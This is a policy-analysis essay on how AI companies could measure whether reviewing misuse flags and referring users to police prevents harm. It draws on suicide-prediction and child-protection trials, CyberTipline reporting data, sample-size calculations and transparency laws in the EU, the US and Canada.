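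McCarthy and colleagues estimated a five-point reduction after adjusting for age and sex, more than double the unadjusted estimate of two points. This is odd because the groups differed only slightly in age and sex, so two points is the safer figure. Small differences in trend also remained before patients were flagged, so the programme may not explain all of the reduction. But staff in closer contact with patients may hear about more of their attempts, which would hide part of a real improvement.

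Other results were mostly favourable too. Flagged patients completed about 0.3 more appointments each over six months, missed a slightly smaller share of their appointments, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Patients who had gone two years without a safety plan became more likely to get one. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

Suicide deaths did not fall under REACH VET. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients before the programme (0.25%). *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed more patients for longer. Using the same kind of comparison with the next risk tier and the earlier period, it estimated that the suicide rate with the programme was 25% higher at 12 months and 8% lower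 at 24 months, but either difference could be due to chance. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy calculate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had.

The 95% confidence interval at 12 months runs from 6% fewer suicides to 67% more, so a large benefit in the first year is unlikely unless the groups differed in ways the comparison missed. The 24-month result is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may do less for the patients most likely to die, who tend to be older than those who survive an attempt, are more often men and use more lethal methods. If so, preventing attempts in general might prevent few deaths.

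The alert threshold limits the programme even more than the response does. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, the model misses 98.1% of suicide deaths among the department's patients, so nearly all the deaths would still occur even if the response saved every flagged patient. This is mainly because the programme flags only one patient in a thousand. In early tests, the suicide rate in that group was 30 times the average, but since the group makes up 0.1% of patients, it would still account for only 3% of suicides. Flagging the top 1% would include more of the patients who die by suicide, but staff would have roughly ten times as many patients to contact.

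About one in 360 flagged patients died by suicide within six months. That PPV would be too low to justify most police referrals, but an unneeded offer of help does little harm.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families. Most of the reports come from teachers, doctors, police officers and others who must by law report suspicions.

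Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score would help the teams choose. Their randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. For one group of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, while the software withheld the scores for the other households. The score predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years, with an AUROC of 0.76. The chance of placement was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of cases.

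The researchers then checked statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval was roughly 43% fewer to 2% more, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. Five other measures were also lower, including emergency visits that better care might have prevented and visits related to drugs or alcohol. An index combining all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was just significant.

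Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. A plain count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, with weaker statistical support. The largest difference was among the children who came to the most harm. Without the score, 1.5% of children were in the worst 1% of the whole sample. With it, the share was about 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children. The researchers had not planned that comparison either. The results make a benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

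The 21% figure also seems large for a tool that changed only which families got a visit. Suppose the score led teams to investigate a tenth of the children in place of others. Those children would have had to avoid an average of about 0.34 hospital visits each to produce the overall fall in injuries, which is twice the average number of visits for all children in the control group. That is possible since a few children suffered much of the harm, but the true effect may well be smaller.

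The teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score, whether or not they had the score. They also investigated no more families overall when they had it. When the teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when they did not, and the children whom the teams chose not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. The teams therefore chose better when they had the score, but they based their choices on something other than the number.

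Part of the explanation is that the score summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation. A child with a long history could score 20 even if the latest report did not describe abuse. A child unknown to the agency would probably score low, even if the report described sexual abuse that state law required the agency to investigate. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. Grimon and Mills think the score let teams concentrate on the new report instead of piecing together old records. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

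Social workers may also have considered whether another visit would help. The county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year, so one more visit might have added little.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, teams using both the score and their own judgement appeared to do at least as well as the score alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. No children were assigned to a group where decisions were based on the score alone.

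The score may also have prevented some needless investigations, which can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, much as a mistaken police referral can. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams had it. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is uncertain.

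The number of investigations stayed the same, so the limit was how many families the county could visit. The benefit came from reviewers choosing better among the cases they had. Judging the score by how often teams followed it would have led the county to conclude that the tool did nothing. An AI company could make this mistake if it gave its reviewers a tool that summarised a user's earlier flags and measured only how often they agreed with it.

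### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Of the three systems, child-abuse reporting depends most on outside agencies. By law, American online platforms that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. NCMEC tries to find out where the suspect and the child are, then passes the report to the police. In the United States, most reports go to regional task forces, which may investigate them, send them to local police or close them, according to Lawfare. The law does not require the police to investigate every report.

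Nobody has run a trial of this system. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact a child who was being blackmailed with sexual images. At that rate, 2,000 reports would lead to about 76 such rescues or contacts, a large benefit even though most reports lead to neither.

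The percentages are rough and don't measure the flags' success rate. Hundreds of reports may concern one offender, so the share of offenders arrested could be higher than the share of reports that lead to an arrest. Many reports concern old images of victims who are now safe, or illegal images that people shared as a joke or in outrage. An arrest for possessing images also may not stop anyone from abusing a child.

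### Correct reports that police cannot use

A report can correctly identify illegal material but lack the information police need to act on it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 10% of the tech industry's reports that year did not contain enough information to show where the offence occurred. Among companies that sent at least 100 reports, 12 left out this information in more than half of their reports. They included Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

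According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the most useful reports include the IP address used for the upload, the time, the file or chat, and whatever the company knows about the suspect and the child. Some companies leave fields blank because executives won't assign engineers to the work. OpenAI says its reports may include the content and information about the user and the victim.

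Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training its AI models. None of Amazon's reports gave police information they could use to find an offender or a victim. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes a statement from Amazon that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024, because the data came from third parties.

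The total is therefore a poor measure of how often people misuse AI to abuse children. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, it makes Amazon's AI products look unusually dangerous even though the company was trying to keep such images out of its models. Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who had AI-made abuse images, or had made or tried to make them. That figure is a better measure of misuse, though several reports may still concern the same person.

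Companies can fix incomplete reports fairly quickly. In April 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley wrote to eight of them about the problem. They had sent 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC later told Grassley that all eight had significantly improved their reports and that police could investigate offenders better as a result (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*). NCMEC had already seen improvements from Amazon AI Services and xAI in the first months of 2026. This is encouraging, but better reports are a process measure, and it is not yet known how many more children police find because of them.

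Human review at the platform also affects what police can do with a file. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform has already viewed it. Platforms often report matches with known images automatically, which is fast and spares their staff from seeing the images. But NCMEC then cannot open the file to judge how urgent it is, and many police officers believe they need a warrant to open it. Grossman and colleagues heard of no judge refusing a warrant, so the main drawback is delay.

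Delays could lead to lost evidence because, at the time of the interviews, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days. Some had deleted it before an officer could get a warrant. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024.

### When police have more reports than they can investigate

A single task-force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. The detective has to read each one, decide whether it describes a crime and work out which police force should handle it, which can take several subpoenas. One officer said that even ten more detectives like him would not be enough without people to carry out searches, examine devices and interview witnesses.

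Detectives also struggle to tell which reports matter most. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of those people is abusing a child. In one case, a report of a single image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Officers often prioritise names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders, but this does not help with a suspect they have never heard of.

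An invented example shows how an increase in the number of correct reports can lead to fewer children being found. Suppose a detective has 1,700 working hours a year and receives 2,000 reports, of which 5% would lead to a child in danger. Reading them at 15 minutes each leaves 1,200 hours, enough to investigate 100 reports at 12 hours each. If the detective can't tell which reports are more likely to lead to a child in danger, those 100 investigations will find about five children. If platforms send twice as many reports of the same quality, reading them takes 1,000 hours. The detective can then investigate only 58 and will find about three children, although twice as many reports would now lead to a child in danger.

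Now suppose the platforms send the original 2,000 reports but add details that help the detective choose which to investigate, so that 15% of the reports investigated lead to a child in danger. The detective finds 15 children, although the software has flagged no more cases and the police have no more staff.

Platforms can also help police by saying what they suspect, but they disagree about whether to do so. One officer kept receiving reports that listed several password changes, which suggested the accounts had been hacked. The platform never said what it thought had happened, so the officer felt obliged to investigate the accounts' owners. Some platform employees worry that a wrong guess could damage a prosecution or make their company liable. Grossman and colleagues favour one platform's approach of giving its assessment and repeatedly reminding police to check it. A misuse reviewer could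 likewise tell police how likely a threat seems and why it might be harmless.

Labelling a report as urgent helps only if platforms do it sparingly. Several officers said they stop other work for a high-priority report, then find that it concerns a child being blackmailed by someone in West Africa, whom they can't easily arrest. Contacting the child may still prevent a suicide, so the label is not necessarily wrong. But officers suspect that some platforms use it to shift blame if the child comes to harm, and officers may take the next urgent report less seriously.

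Platforms also get little feedback on which reports were useful. Police do not have to tell NCMEC what happened to a report. NCMEC avoids telling platforms what to look for because a court has treated it as part of the government. If it directed the platforms' searches, courts might treat them as government searches and exclude the evidence. American police who told an AI company which conversations to look for could run into the same problem.

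OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in three months, far fewer than the millions of CyberTipline reports. Police may be able to give each referral proper attention now, but that would be harder if several AI companies lowered their referral thresholds at once. Even if all of one company's referrals were correct, they could then have to wait behind those from other companies.

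## Testing whether reviews of AI misuse flags prevent harm

Researchers could evaluate the suicide-prevention and child-protection programmes because health systems had recorded what happened to people afterwards. An AI company has no such records about its users. It may know someone only by an email address, and once it closes the account, it can no longer see what the person writes.

### What the company cannot see

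A company may not notice even when a banned user returns to its own service. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the attack made her name public. If a banned user commits a less widely reported crime, the company may never hear of it. Counting the attacks that reach the news would therefore miss some harm, especially in places with few reporters.

Banned users can also go elsewhere. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Suppose a company bans 100 scammers, of whom 40 give up and 60 carry on with another company's chatbot. The first company can see in its logs that all 100 have gone, but not that 60 are still running scams. To learn this, it would need data from its competitors, or from the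 banks and police who hear from victims.

The number of flags is a poor measure of harm, because people who keep using a chatbot may change what they write. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that people will change their conversations with chatbots, or stop having them, if they think anything they say could lead to a police report. If violent messages became rarer after a well-publicised arrest, fewer people might be planning violence, or fewer might just be telling the chatbot about it.

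A prevented attack also leaves no record. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge in the Florida case, but that charge does not establish that an attack was prevented. Doctors can rarely tell which patients an alert saved either, so hospitals compare groups of patients. About one in ten patients with an alert died in Bailey's trial, so a few hundred patients in each group would be enough to detect a halving of deaths. Serious violence by chatbot users is much rarer, so a similar trial would need far larger groups.

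### How many accounts a trial would need

Suppose one flagged account in 1,000 leads to serious violence if the company does nothing, and a response would halve that. Researchers assign flagged accounts at random to get the response or not. They need this many accounts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of accounts that lead to violence without the response (0.001) and p₂ is the share with it (0.0005). The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real halving, at 80%. The square bracket comes to about 0.0015 and the squared difference to 0.00000025, so n is about 47,000 per group, or 94,000 accounts in total. The researchers would expect about 47 violent users in the group without the response and 23 or 24 in the group with it.

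The table shows how the number changes with the outcome, the size of the effect and the company's knowledge of what happened:

| Outcome | Without response | With response | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another violent message within a month | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Serious violence, higher-risk accounts | 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| Serious violence | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| Serious violence, if the company hears of a quarter of cases | 0.025% | 0.0125% | 188,000 |
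| Serious violence, if the response prevents a fifth of it | 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

Wrong matches would add to the problem, because researchers who looked users up in court records by name would sometimes find a stranger's conviction. If this happened for one account in 1,000 in both groups, the halving would look like a fall of a quarter, and the trial would need about 110,000 accounts per group.

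This trial needs 94,000 users, and Anthropic banned over 100 times that many accounts in half a year. But many of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, so the rate of violence among the banned users could be far below one in 1,000. The users OpenAI refers to the police are much more dangerous, but at 200 referrals a quarter, it would take almost 120 years to reach 94,000. At the 5% rate in the second row, 1,800 users would be enough, and OpenAI would refer that many in just over two years. The obstacle to that trial is ethical, because OpenAI would have to leave half of those users unreported.

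A company could easily run the trial in the first row, but a user who stops sending violent messages may have calmed down or become more careful. Companies can learn more by separately testing each step before the outcome.

### Checking the flags and the reviewers

A company can run a new flag silently before using it, as MetroHealth and Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. The software records which conversations it would flag while reviewers continue to work from the existing flags. Suppose the new classifier picks out 2,000 conversations in a month and the old one has already flagged 1,700 of them. The new classifier adds only the other 300, since reviewers would have read the rest anyway. If reviewers read those 300 and judge six to be serious, they read 50 more conversations for each serious case the new flag adds. The company also learns how much earlier the new flag appears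 in the cases that both classifiers catch.

A silent test, in which nobody sees the flags, is riskier here than in a hospital because there may be no one else watching the user. The company could reduce the risk by having someone read the highest-scoring new flags every day, or by testing the classifier on conversations that reviewers have already dealt with.

Reviewers' mistakes are hardest to find among the flags they dismissed. The company could pay an outside specialist to reread a random sample of these. If the specialist rereads 500 of 10,000 dismissed flags and thinks five should have gone to the police, there are probably about 100 such cases among the 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 230. If the specialist finds none, there could still be 60 or 70. The sample should also include some cases that reviewers did refer. The specialist should not know what the first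 reviewer decided or what the user did later, because hindsight would make some reasonable dismissals look wrong.

CIGI describes a proposal for companies to report worrying users to an independent commission, much as Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a government agency. Trained threat assessors at the commission would decide which cases the police need to see. The same assessors could also reread dismissed flags from several companies and apply one standard to all of them. However, more strangers would then read private conversations, most of which are harmless. A second reading also measures consistency better than danger, because two careful readers can agree and both be wrong.

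Planted test cases avoid part of this problem because the correct answer is known in advance. Staff write an invented conversation that clearly meets the referral threshold, put it into the queue and record whether and how quickly the reviewer refers it. If reviewers catch 51 of 60, their sensitivity on such cases is 85%, with a confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. The test should stop just before anyone contacts the police. Planted cases must be rare, since reviewers who expect one every hour will read more carefully than usual. The result may still be too favourable, because an invented threat is likely to be clearer than a real one.

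### Measuring what a response does

Stanford's comparison of patients just above and just below an alert threshold could work for some misuse flags. The company would need a numerical score, a fixed threshold and the same information about users on both sides of it. Bans make the last condition hard to meet, because the company can see what users just below the threshold write but not what banned users do. The method suits milder responses, such as warnings, which leave both groups on the service. It describes only borderline users, but a company needs to know about those users when it considers moving the threshold. Serious violence would almost certainly be too rare among them to measure.

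The company could also compare outcomes between reviewers. Suppose it assigns flags to reviewers at random, and one refers 2% of cases to the police while another refers 6%. The users each reviewer sees should be about equally dangerous, so a difference in later violence would probably be due to the reviewers' decisions. This method doesn't take protection away from anyone for the sake of research, but it would need far more accounts than a direct trial because the two reviewers treat only about four cases in 100 differently.

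New features are good candidates for a staggered rollout. Rijo reports that OpenAI's October safeguards were to begin rolling out within weeks. Constantin reports that the company is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. OpenAI could randomly choose which countries get the parent alerts first, then compare them with the countries still waiting in the same months. It could ask parents in both groups whether their child had got help, and count how many teenagers with paused accounts later had them closed. Every country would eventually get the alerts. With only a dozen or so countries, though, one unusual country could distort the result, and teenagers in the waiting countries might change their behaviour after reading about the alerts online.

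For police referrals, a company needs the police to report back. It could agree with them on a short form that officers return one month after a referral and again after a year. Officers would record whether they already knew of the person, how soon they made contact, what they found and whether the person later hurt anyone. Suppose police return forms for 150 of 200 referrals. They already knew about 60 of the 150 people, and among the other 90 they found 18 who had taken steps towards an attack. Those 18 referrals are the most likely to have prevented an attack, though some of the people might have stopped anyway. Some of the 60 referrals about people the police already knew may also have helped, if they gave officers new information.

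The forms would provide no comparison group. If 195 of 200 referred users hurt nobody in the following year, the police visits may have prevented harm, or most of the 195 may never have intended any. A comparison with users whose flags reviewers dismissed would help, but the company should not give police a list of people it considers harmless. A statistics agency could match both groups against court records and return only totals. American companies would need legal advice on this arrangement, because the limits on government-directed searches that keep NCMEC from guiding platforms might apply to it.

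### What a company could ethically randomise

Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better and neither option leaves a person in danger. A comparison of two supportive messages meets both conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced new interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. OpenAI could randomly assign users to see one of two versions of such a message, then count how many in each group made another harmful request. In both groups, ChatGPT would still refuse the request and OpenAI would still send every legally required report.

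A company could also randomise the order in which it reviews low-risk flags. If reviewers can't read everything the same day, some flags have to wait, and random order is no less fair than order of arrival. Comparing flags reviewed sooner with those reviewed later would show whether faster review changes anything, such as how many scam messages a user produces before a ban. Any flag found to involve a threat to someone's life would leave the trial and go straight to a reviewer. Another trial could give half the reviewers a summary of the user's earlier flags, as the Colorado county did with its risk score.

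Such trials still need someone outside the team to watch the results and stop the trial if necessary. Wilson's kidney trial suggests that even an intervention that seems harmless may do damage.

Withholding referrals for a trial is harder to justify when threats are credible and imminent. A trial at the 5% rate would leave 900 dangerous users unreported. About 45 of them would commit serious violence, and referrals would have prevented about half of those cases. Control patients in the hospital trials still had ordinary care, but a person threatened by one of these users might have no protection at all and would not have agreed to take part. A reviewer who believes that an attack is likely and that police could stop it also has no real doubt that referral is better.

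The company could still randomise how it reports these threats, as long as it reports all of them immediately. Half the referrals could go to a national agency such as the FBI and half directly to local police, or half could include the reviewer's assessment of how likely the threat is to be carried out. The forms from the police would show which version led to faster contact. A test like this might have been useful in the South Korean case, where officers arrived eight days after the message.

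Randomising police referrals among users whose flags a company would normally dismiss would send officers to the homes of people who are nearly all harmless. Offering a random half of these users a milder response, such as a message suggesting a helpline, would be much easier to justify. Some might argue for randomising referrals in borderline cases, since reviewers are unsure about those.

### What a company would have to publish

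Outsiders can't run most of these tests, but they could judge the results if companies published at least these figures for each type of harm:

| Figure | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Flags raised, and how many people they concern | One person can cause hundreds of flags |
| Flags read by a person, with typical and longest waits | A correct review can come too late |
| Flags dismissed, and errors found on rereading a sample | Reveals missed cases |
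| Warnings, pauses and bans | Separates violence from broken commercial terms |
| Appeals and reversals | Reveals some of the mistaken bans |
| Police referrals by country, and time from message to referral | Reveals delays and differences between countries |
| What police found, including how often they did not reply | Separates new information from old, and real plans from jokes |
| Known violence by referred, banned and dismissed users | The closest available measure of the outcome |

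Companies should also give the date of any threshold change so that outsiders can interpret trends. They should combine the figures for countries with only a few referrals so that nobody can identify the people involved.

OpenAI's quarterly total of referrals and Anthropic's totals for bans, appeals and reversals fill in parts of three rows. Other published totals are easy to misread without definitions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026. This total doesn't count OpenAI's own warnings to the police. The same page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC containing 126,226 pieces of content, so at least 371 reports had no piece of content of their own.

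OpenAI's Community Safety Report could provide more of this data, but Rijo notes that the company can decide which findings are "meaningful" enough to share. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends automatically or how often it misjudges a user's age.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the services it covers to report on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. This reporting is relevant to several rows of the table. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025, and Anthropic has published a report for May to December of that year. However, the Act applies to only some features of Claude, and moderation error rates are weak evidence of whether anyone was hurt afterwards.

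American states have concentrated on how chatbots interact with their users. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the laws of New York, California and Hawaii, which are in force, with those of nine other states, which take effect in 2027. The common requirements are that companies tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors, have a crisis protocol and keep their chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. A company could meet all four requirements without finding out whether its crisis protocol helps anyone.

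California went further in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1119. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the bill requires risk assessments before release and opens the safety of children's chatbots to audit. An independent auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures and whether its figures are correct, but will have no information on outcomes to check if the company never collected any.

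Canada's Bill C-34 comes closest to requiring the information in the table. Companies would have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), and disclose how often they notify them, according to a client alert from the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Canadians could then see whether a rise in referrals followed a change in the criteria, but neither requirement covers what the police found.

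The proposed regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could obtain more information. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* says the commission would have rights of access to companies' data and could issue guidance on when to contact the police. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Penalties this large could discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes, so the regulator would have to treat an honestly reported error rate differently from a failure to measure one.

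The bill may also leave out some serious misuse. It defines a chatbot service as one that the public can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT and Claude probably qualify, but a coding tool built on the same model might not, and hackers may well prefer the coding tool.

The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The minister says he is open to changes, though MediaPolicy.ca doubts he means it, and the government has the votes to reject any it dislikes. A short amendment could require companies to publish what police tell them about each year's referrals, but it would achieve little unless the police also had to reply.
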